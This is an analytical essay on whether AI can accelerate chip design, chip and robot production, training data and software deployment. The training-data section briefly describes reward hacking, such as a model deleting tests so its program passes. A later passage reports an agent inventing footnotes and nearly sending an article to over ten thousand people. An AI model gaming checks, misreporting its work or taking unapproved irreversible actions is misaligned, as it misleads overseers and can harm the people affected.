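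Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said the San Diego team had skipped the practice phase, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. They also said the team had used a twentieth of the processes that gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below. They described a blind study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Licence terms forbid Google from naming the programs or publishing the full comparison. *Nature* had meanwhile reviewed the original paper again and published an addendum instead of a correction.

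Both sides had something at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the AlphaChip work. According to their reply, Markov held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written the unpublished Google test.

The San Diego team (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) then repeated its test to address the objections. In the 2025 revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the team started from Google's pre-trained model, used about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before and added 7-nanometre designs. The table gives the results for Ariane, a small processor that is the only 7-nanometre test case Google has made public.

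| Method | Estimated wire length | AlphaChip's own score (lower is better) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.94 m | 0.76 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 0.75 | 11 hours |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 0.75 m | 0.95 | about a minute |
| Human experts | 0.93 m | 1.13 | not given |

Google would run AlphaChip faster than this, because the San Diego team used hardware that was about 2.6 times slower and trained for twice the suggested number of rounds. Even after correcting for both, AlphaChip would take about 11 hours, compared with a minute.

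Nine further tests covered three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of them, while AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how late signals arrive. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests on the larger designs. AlphaChip therefore has some use, but on public designs it looks no better than the alternatives and takes far more computing power to run.

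Google's internal results could still be right. TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better than public processors do, and Cheng and colleagues left out a newer version that also uses another placement program, because they wanted to test the 2021 claims. Google also has little reason to put poor layouts into chips that its whole AI business relies on. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the method, even after it was ahead on the metrics. A 2026 paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, still treats expert-level layout as a goal for this kind of method.

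For the link between AI and faster chips, whether the chips came sooner matters more than who wins this argument. Goldie and colleagues give tape-out dates for AlphaChip's layouts: August 2020 for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, September 2021 for 15 blocks of the v5p and October 2022 for 25 blocks of Trillium. Both intervals were 13 months, so the only public dates show no sign of a shorter schedule, even though AlphaChip's share of the work grew. This doesn't show that AlphaChip saved no time, because Google may plan for one tape-out a year and newer chips are more complex.

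General-purpose agents are not yet reliable at physical design either. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks. The models were much better at understanding the concepts than at getting results with the design software.

### Masks and process development

Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so the pattern it prints on the silicon differs from the mask's. Engineers simulate this effect and distort the mask to compensate, which takes a lot of computing. Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to rewrite its simulation software. Google DeepMind reports a "multi-fold" speedup that lets Substrate run much larger simulations. The announcement doesn't include the original speed or information on whether any wafers improved, and both companies stand to benefit from a favorable result.

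The value of a faster simulation depends on the experiments that follow it. Suppose each round of development takes an eight-hour simulation and a six-week test on wafers. Cutting the simulation to two hours shortens the round by less than 1%. But if larger simulations mean the engineers need only four rounds instead of six, the project takes a third less time. To speed up chipmaking much, Substrate's result would have to reduce the number of rounds.

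Evidence is even scarcer for the rest of process development. Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design* lists transistor models, simulation and testing among the areas where chipmakers are turning to AI. But manufacturers treat their factories' settings and yields as trade secrets, so AI could be helping TSMC a good deal without outsiders knowing.

### The claims of Ricursive Intelligence

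Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and launched Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate chip design. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, with fewer than ten employees.

Ricursive Intelligence claims that it will cut chip design from years to weeks. *Ricursive Intelligence*, a page by Radical Ventures, one of the company's investors, presents the chip technology loop as a business plan. The funding shows that investors think the plan could work, but it is not evidence that it does.

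AlphaChip, the founders' best-known result, covers one part of one step in chip design. Getting from years to weeks would require a similar gain in nearly all the other steps. If verification took half of a two-year project and AI could not speed it up, the project would still take at least a year, however fast the rest became. "Weeks" can only refer to the design, because the factory needs months to make new chips.

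Cheaper chip design could matter even if it were no faster. Sequoia Capital, also an investor, estimates in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that labour makes up 50% to 70% of the cost of a design. If AI replaced all of that labour at negligible cost, designs would cost between a third and half as much. Companies could then afford to design chips for uses now too small to justify the cost, including chips specialised for a single AI model.

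### Why this stage may lag behind software

The cases above support some of Forethought's reasons for expecting AI to automate chip research after software. The layout tests show how much private data can matter. Cheng and colleagues compared Google's AlphaChip model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, with a version they had trained on variants of public designs. On the largest version of Ariane, Google's model produced wiring about 30% shorter. Outsiders can use that model because Google released it, but the TPU blocks are private, so they cannot train the next one on them.

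Customers' secrecy also limits what a supplier of AI tools can learn. Verkor gives each customer a separate copy of its agent, and no code or memories pass between the copies. An agent that learns a useful trick on one company's chip therefore cannot use it on a competitor's, whereas human engineers take such knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Some of the knowledge was never written down. Krishna and colleagues mention the "tricks" and "recipes" of master processor designers, and the expertise needed to use design software. A program could infer a scoring rule from experts' finished layouts, and so learn what they value without anyone having to explain it. This requires expert layouts, which also belong to the chip companies.

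Software researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. For example, an agent can run new training code to see whether it is faster. AlphaChip instead learns from a quick estimate based on wire length, density and congestion, because completing the full layout for every attempt would take too long. Among 30 good layouts, Cheng and colleagues found that this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the final wire length and less than 0.1 with the two measures of timing, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An AI that got much better at optimizing the estimate could therefore produce chips that were hardly better.

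Delays are longest in process engineering. An agent whose experiments take ten minutes can run about 1,000 in a week, one after another. An engineer who waits six weeks for wafers gets fewer than nine rounds in a year. Extra AI engineers could plan more wafers per round but couldn't make the next round start sooner.

AI companies can avoid part of this problem because several already have chips of their own, so they don't have to wait for chip companies to share data. Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium, and OpenAI works with Broadcom. Such a company can train a model on its past designs and on observations of its engineers at work, and it can choose what to build next. Google applied its own agent, AlphaEvolve, to its own chip. A company that also bought a maker of design software, or worked more closely with its manufacturer, could remove more of the barriers.

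The reply is strongest for architecture, logic design, verification and layout. It is much weaker for process development, because TSMC and ASML hold that knowledge and, as suppliers to competing AI companies, have a reason not to share it with any one of those companies. Integration also doesn't shorten the wait for wafers. AI is therefore unlikely to take over all of chip research at a single date. AI companies may automate most of the design of their own chips while the processes used to make them improve at about the same pace as before.

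### Signs of a link from better models to better chips

The time from the start of a design to volume production would be better evidence that chips are improving faster, since it includes every step and every delay between steps. A count of AI-designed blocks or of engineers who use agents would not show this. If the time fell from 30 months to 20 for chips of similar complexity, without more staff or more failed tape-outs, something in the process would have become much faster. Measuring it would require records that few companies publish, because they rarely say when they started work on a chip.

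The other sign would be faster growth in computing power per dollar relative to research effort, since chip companies could also speed up progress by hiring. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If the industry doubled its human staff, laboratories and test wafers and got seven doublings, AI would be a plausible cause of the extra two, which would give four times as much computing power per dollar as the trend predicts. Manufacturing costs would be a better basis for this test than sale prices, because performance per dollar also rises when Nvidia accepts a lower profit margin.

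The agents of 2026 could not have produced either sign yet, because a leading chip started in January 2026 would normally reach the market between July 2027 and January 2029. Engineers designed most of the chips on sale today when AI could do much less of the work, so the ordinary schedules of those chips are weak evidence about what current models can do.

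## Factories, power and robots: what industrial records say about speed

Chip designers rarely publish when they started work on a chip, but more information is public about factories and data centres. Companies tell their investors what they are building and when it should open, and research groups estimate the companies' output. These figures cover the stages with the most physical work, so they give an idea of how fast the stack can grow while people still build it.

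### Growth without automated factories

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though growth is now slower than that average. It estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Total installed computing power can grow faster than yearly additions for a while after such a rush. In 2025 the total tripled, although newly installed computing power was only 2.7 times that of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the world had 10 units at the end of 2024, including 7.4 added that year, then adding 2.7 times as much in 2025 would mean about 20 new units and a total of about 30. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

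The 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power did not require anyone to automate a chip factory, and part of it came from better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the gain in performance per chip at roughly 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the number of chips has to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to account for the rest. One H100 counts for about three of its predecessor, the A100, so replacing an A100 with an H100 roughly triples computing power without adding a chip. Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

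AI companies also took over factory capacity that used to serve other customers. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia shipped about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and about 550,000 a year later. A new fab usually takes longer than a year to build, so most of this increase must have come from fabs that already existed.

Diverting existing production to AI is easier for some chip components than for others. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data, and advanced packaging to join the two, such as TSMC's CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, PCs and other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI chip designers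 could get more advanced logic by outbidding those customers, without waiting for new fabs.

Packaging and memory had no such reserve, so suppliers had to add capacity. CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers paid for much of the expansion through their orders. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

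Outbidding phone makers can get AI more wafers only until AI uses the entire supply. If AI's use of advanced logic grew 1.6-fold a year from 12% of supply, and supply stayed the same, AI would need all of it after about four and a half years. TSMC is adding capacity, which postpones that date, but Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

Growth in new computing power has slowed from its 2023 rate, even as AI has become far more useful to programmers. The slowdown doesn't suggest that AI research is speeding up chip production, but it isn't strong evidence against a speedup, because 2023 was an exceptional year and companies planned most of today's factories before they had capable AI agents. The rate of 2.5-fold a year is more useful as a baseline. Showing that AI has sped up production would require growth above this baseline that higher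 spending does not explain.

### Where the limits are now

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has moved several times. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, but memory took its place as TSMC added packaging lines. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 141 on the older H200. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. All three HBM suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers of SK Hynix, one of the three, have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for lithography machines.

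Chip packaging is also still in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that demand for CoWoS packaging exceeds supply, although the company adds a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026).

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that builders have finished its second Arizona fab and that high-volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027. So TSMC needs another nine to eleven months after construction to install the machines and get them working.

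Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that one new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. If work on the later one began only when Wei described it in October 2026, TSMC would go from an empty site to mass production in 15 to 20 months. This is a lower bound, since preparations may well have started earlier, but it suggests that an experienced company building at home might need less than three years.

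More money would not necessarily bring these dates forward. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its 2026 sales forecast in October but kept its capital spending budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC may be cautious, or it may be unable to turn extra cash into fabs within a few months. Even in existing factories, manufacturers make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before, so starting more wafers today brings more chips in about four months.

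The fabs in turn depend on ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. ASML (2026) says it can make around 65 of its standard EUV machines this year. It plans to make 30% more in 2027 (about 85) and is looking into another 30% for 2028 (about 110). By October, the company was saying that this planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

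Output that grows by 30% a year takes more than two and a half years to double, while the computing power of new AI chips doubles in about nine months. Both rates can hold at once because lithography machines work for years, so the number in use would keep rising even if ASML sold the same number every year. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and NOWnews reports that TSMC is converting some equipment from an older process to a newer one.

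ASML intends to raise output without new clean rooms by making better use of its existing ones, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Better planning could plausibly help, so AI might raise physical output here before robots do.

Data centres have grown faster than lithography. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. The table converts these figures to yearly rates.

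| Part of the stack | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 2.2-fold | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Value of the HBM market | 1.9-fold | 2024 to 2025 |
| ASML's capacity for standard EUV machines | 1.3-fold | planned for 2027 |
| Power of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |

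The HBM figure is in dollars, so it includes price rises as well as extra memory. The last two rows differ by a factor of about 1.4, which matches the roughly 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips. These efficiency gains in effect provide part of data centres' growth without new power stations.

The rest needs new electricity. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected in September 2025 that the power demand of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year. It predicted that companies would spread large jobs across several data centres so that no single site needs too much power. It concluded that growth could continue on trend until 2030, though it listed energy as one possible bottleneck.

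TSMC has sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supply, and Wei says they came back with good news. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, since stalled data centre projects would leave its fabs idle, but it also has a reason to sound confident to investors. Records for the largest sites are also limited, because they count projects that got their power and leave out those still waiting for a grid connection, so they cannot show whether the grid is already slowing the industry down.

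### What AI could save on a three-year project

Suppose a new fab takes 36 months, and 6 of those months go to mental work such as design and planning. If AI does this part ten times faster, it takes 0.6 months and the whole project takes 30.6. The speed-up is 36/30.6, or about 1.18. Even if the mental work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.2.

The number of fabs may rise by even less. Construction crews and installers still spend 30 months on each one, so if crews are scarce, they complete as many fabs a year as before, though each fab opens 5.4 months sooner.

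To do better, AI has to shorten the other 30 months. Suppose these consist of 18 months of construction followed by 12 months of installing and testing machines. With a better plan, installers might be able to start in the finished part of the building six months before construction ends. The project would then take 24.6 months, a speed-up of about 1.46 times. Mental work can therefore save more time than it takes up if it changes the order of the physical work.

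Faster construction would also help. If robots, extra crews or better direction of existing crews halved the construction time, the project would take 21.6 months without any overlap, a speed-up of 1.67. Reusing an existing building could save even more time.

All of this assumes that the machines are ready when the building is. In the original schedule, they arrive in month 24. If the supplier is sold out and cannot deliver them earlier, the fab still opens in month 36, however quickly the planners and builders finish. This is a realistic problem because ASML is short of capacity through 2028, and solving it requires speeding up ASML and its suppliers too.

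### How quickly robots could multiply

Robots could shorten the physical work if there were enough of them and they were good enough. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their estimates therefore describe the start of Forethought's chip production loop, before the loop's output begins to speed up its own growth.

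| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the most striking, but it is also the least reliable because very small numbers double easily. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't do much useful work yet. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security.

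To estimate how much a surge in demand could speed this up, Denain and Rivière compare production growth before and during wars. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. More recently, the war in Ukraine raised growth in American and European production of artillery shells from roughly zero to 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that such a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise its growth to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold a year, doubling production every five to eight months.

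Two of the six cases in the main table fall outside this range. American synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth, while small attack drones went only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold. Denain and Rivière don't know whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. The cases could be too pessimistic because demand for a machine that can replace manual workers could be larger than demand for anything in the table, or too optimistic because a wartime government can order a car factory to make tanks.

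Building new factories would be the first delay. In China, a robot factory could be ready in 6 to 9 months with unlimited funding, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a robot factory takes two years or more. Western firms can save some of that time by converting old car plants, as Ford did in Louisville in 8 to 10 months.

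Two years is 2.7 times as long as nine months, a far bigger ratio than the 1.18 in the invented example, and China achieves the shorter time with human crews. Much of the time it takes to build a Western factory is therefore not due to a lack of robots. AI that helped organise construction might save some of that time, although it would not by itself change permits or local supply chains. Chip fabs may gain less, because they need clean rooms and machines from a sold-out supplier.

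Finding workers looks like a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people would be needed to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, mostly in jobs that don't need advanced skills.

Parts are a tighter limit, and the scarcest are precision reducers. A reducer trades an electric motor's speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. If none went to anything else, each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number produced in 2025.

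At the recent pace, humanoid production would reach this limit after about five doublings, or two and a half years. But the limit will rise, because making reducers takes far less precision than making chips and requires no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 reasonable minimums, and think a surge in demand could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. More dexterous robots would offset part of this increase. Each hand in Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators, the parts that move a joint, and hands like these could triple the number of reducers per robot.

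The study finds that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. Replacing 20 million of them one for one would take two years at 10 million robots a year, or 40 years at 500,000. A robot that works day and night could do the work of several people, but other industries would also want robots.

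### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

In the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss whether robots would be good enough, and Lee's first doubt is about their hands. Humanoids can already walk and dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. Collier, the moderator, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record the data they would need to learn this. A possible reply is that other sensors could fill the gap, just as lidar and radar help self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

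Cotra thinks robots' software is probably a bigger problem than their hardware. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful almost at once. She would like to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, because the answer would help show whether such hands don't exist because nobody knows how to make them or because making them isn't profitable. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

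Denain and Rivière's robot study gives Cotra some support. It reports that software has often made up for weak hardware, for example by letting simple grippers do high-precision tasks. But bigger knobs are easier to fit in a warehouse than inside a lithography machine, and Lee thinks fabs still need people to fix complicated machines.

Lee's second doubt is about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asks whether, if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. Waymo's self-driving car software handled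 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

Lee's point also applies to the production figures. The number of robots at work can never exceed yearly production multiplied by how many years a robot lasts. At 500,000 robots a year, that limit is 500,000 if each robot lasts one year and 5 million if each lasts ten. Doubling how long robots last would therefore add as many working robots in the long run as doubling production, but sales figures wouldn't show the gain.

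The third doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that AI companies could train their systems on what the fab workers know, because automating that work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

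The first answer may depend on TSMC training such a system itself, since it has reason to keep its knowledge from AI companies. The second is limited by how slow process engineering experiments are. An AI that had to wait four months for finished chips before correcting a setting would get about three attempts a year. But measurements during production would reveal many mistakes sooner, and a fab can test different settings side by side, so learning might be slow but not take decades.

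Lee's thought experiment is a hard test because it removes the experts overnight. That makes it relevant to adequacy, which requires production to continue without people. But AI could speed up chip production while the experts stayed. It could learn beside them for years, and they could handle whatever it had not learned.

### How much chip factories depend on their staff

Lee asks whether staff are the bottleneck in a fab, and the question remains open. Collier answers that plans to make more chips in the United States keep running into a shortage of people with the right training. Lee wonders whether the problem there is labour at all, or expertise that is hard to move out of Taiwan. Fabs that lack workers need robots, but if the shortage is of expertise, an AI adviser that could tell a technician in Arizona what a veteran in Taiwan would do might be enough.

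NOWnews reports that TSMC has moved the start date of its second Arizona fab slightly earlier, to the third quarter of 2027, so a lack of trained staff does not seem to be delaying it much. This is limited evidence because it covers one project and relies on the company's own schedule.

Chip companies and Epoch AI describe shortages of packaging lines, memory and lithography machines. People build and install all of these, so a shortage of skilled workers at a supplier could look like a shortage of machines to its customers. Sales and capacity figures can't separate the two.

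It is just as unclear how automated the leading fabs are today. Lee thinks machines do most of the routine work, but this is a guess, and neither he nor Cotra has a figure for how many people a fab needs to make a given number of wafers. Without that figure, nobody can say how far chip production is from adequacy, or whether it is getting closer.

The missing figure matters less for the speed of an existing fab. Suppose the machines that limit its output are idle 10% of the time while waiting for a technician. Robots that eliminated this delay would raise output by about 11%, whether the fab employed a hundred people or several thousand. A much larger increase would need better processes or more fabs, and building more fabs depends on people who pour concrete and assemble lithography machines.

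## Data and deployment: field evidence on whether faster work becomes finished output

New chips add to AI progress only if a company has data to train models on, and staff or customers who use the models. Producing data and deploying models are mostly mental work, so AI could speed them up long before robots can build a factory. The public evidence on data is mainly about spending. The evidence on deployment is better, because field studies have followed software developers from writing code to releasing products. These studies show that much of the gain from AI is lost before release.

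### What models learn from

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, most of it for other people to read. AI can filter or rephrase this text, but it can't add to the record of what humans know. Models then practise on tasks. Sometimes an expert writes a question and grades the model's answers. Other times the model works in a training environment, a simulated workplace with a scoring system. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes environments that contain copies of business software such as Salesforce, along with tasks and a verifier for each task, which can be a software test or a marking guide.

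Synthetic data comes from a model instead of a person. AI can make it without human help where a program can check the answers, as in much of programming and mathematics. A model can write ten thousand exercises, attempt them all and keep only the solutions that pass. This is much harder for legal opinions, because it takes a lawyer to judge whether a plausible opinion is good.

Physical data is slower to collect. A robot that needs five minutes for each attempt at a repair takes more than five hours to make 64 attempts, whereas a data centre can run 64 copies of a software task at once. Extra robots or a simulation would help, but someone has to buy the robots or check the simulation against real machines.

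### Spending on human experts

AI companies still pay people for training data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, cites a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that this spending exceeded $10 billion that year, with most of it coming from about five companies. That is about a fifth of what the four main designers of AI chips spent on components in the same year.

Handshake began as a job site for graduates and now supplies experts to AI companies. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its gross annualised revenue from this work has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Sequoia Capital quotes a supplier whose experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. The supplier uses models to help build its environments but still describes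 humans as central.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Environments for math and coding tasks came first, and those for office work, such as filing reports, are now growing quickly. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

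Some RL environments are cheap. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that build environments, some of which hire developers to copy websites for about $20,000 per site. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, so most of a billion-dollar budget must go to something harder to make.

Quality control is one reason for the cost. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were very worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Finding and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of work. If a model wrote both the task and the scoring program, it could leave a loophole that the next model learned to exploit, and producing more tasks this way would make the problem worse.

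The rise in spending suggests that companies had no cheaper substitute of the same quality. It doesn't prove that AI is failing to automate this work. If models made each expert three times as productive and companies wanted six times as many tasks, the hours of expert work would still double.

Cheap training tasks may also cost more than they save. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of a training task. A model attempts the task 64 times in a training run, using 500,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per run, or $2,400 if the company uses the task in five runs. Mechanize argues that saving a little on the task would waste much of that money. The argument favours vendors of expensive tasks, and $15 may be far more than a company pays to run its own model. At $3 per million tokens, all five runs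 would cost $480. Still, a company that uses a model to write tasks almost for free saves little if models learn less from those tasks.

### Whether data will run short

The growth models left open whether data will become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as more data. If a new method doubles what a model learns from each page, a million pages become as useful as two million were before.

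But the study's estimates are for pretraining, where text is plentiful, while companies are now buying training tasks in particular fields. A better algorithm can get more out of 1,000 accounting tasks, but it helps little in a field where nobody has written any tasks.

Chip manufacturing is close to being such a field, because a developer can't copy a fab's secret records the way it can copy a website from the outside. A data shortage is therefore more likely to produce models that are excellent at software and mediocre at running a factory than to stop AI progress altogether. That imbalance would weaken the link from AI research to chip production.

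### From a trained model to useful work

A trained model is useful only once a company has enough chips to run it and has connected it to the files and programs that the job requires. Someone must also decide how to check the model's output and what it may do without approval. Benchmarks don't measure most of this work. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

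One of Epoch AI's researchers then asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's newsletter and website, a tedious job that takes about two hours. One agent resorted to reading the text from screenshots. Another copied the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand people.

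Newer models may well do this job properly. But the researcher was watching and could step in. An agent that works overnight needs either permission to publish the article itself or a person to publish it in the morning. If it has to wait for a person, finishing faster doesn't get the article out any sooner.

### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's help carries over from one stage of software work to the next. They studied more than 100,000 developers, using public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users use AI privately.

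The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and add them to the shared code. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work alone and submit the result.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
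| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. These totals combine separate estimates, some from 2022 and some from later years, so no single group of developers showed a 180% gain. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases. If the agents' work led developers to release more, the true increase is above 30%.

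People may also adopt new tools when they are already busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that entire rise came from developers adopting Docker when they were already busy, an effect of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and AI adds to only one of the two. They fitted a simple model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code:

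gain at the next stage = [0.75 × (gain at this stage)^−3 + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts multipliers of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The predicted 9% rise in releases is close to the measured 10%. Even unlimited code would have raised releases by only about 9.5%, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all of the possible gain.

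Fitting two parameters to five results does not provide strong evidence for a law of production. The model also holds human effort fixed at each stage, though people who write code faster can spend more time on reviews. Supervised agents did much better than the model predicts because they also help with the later stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as AI takes on more stages, and the gap between 180% and 30% may narrow.

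### Whether anyone uses the new software

Releasing software does not make it useful, so Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Android apps and Chrome extensions increased less. But the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not grow in any of these stores.

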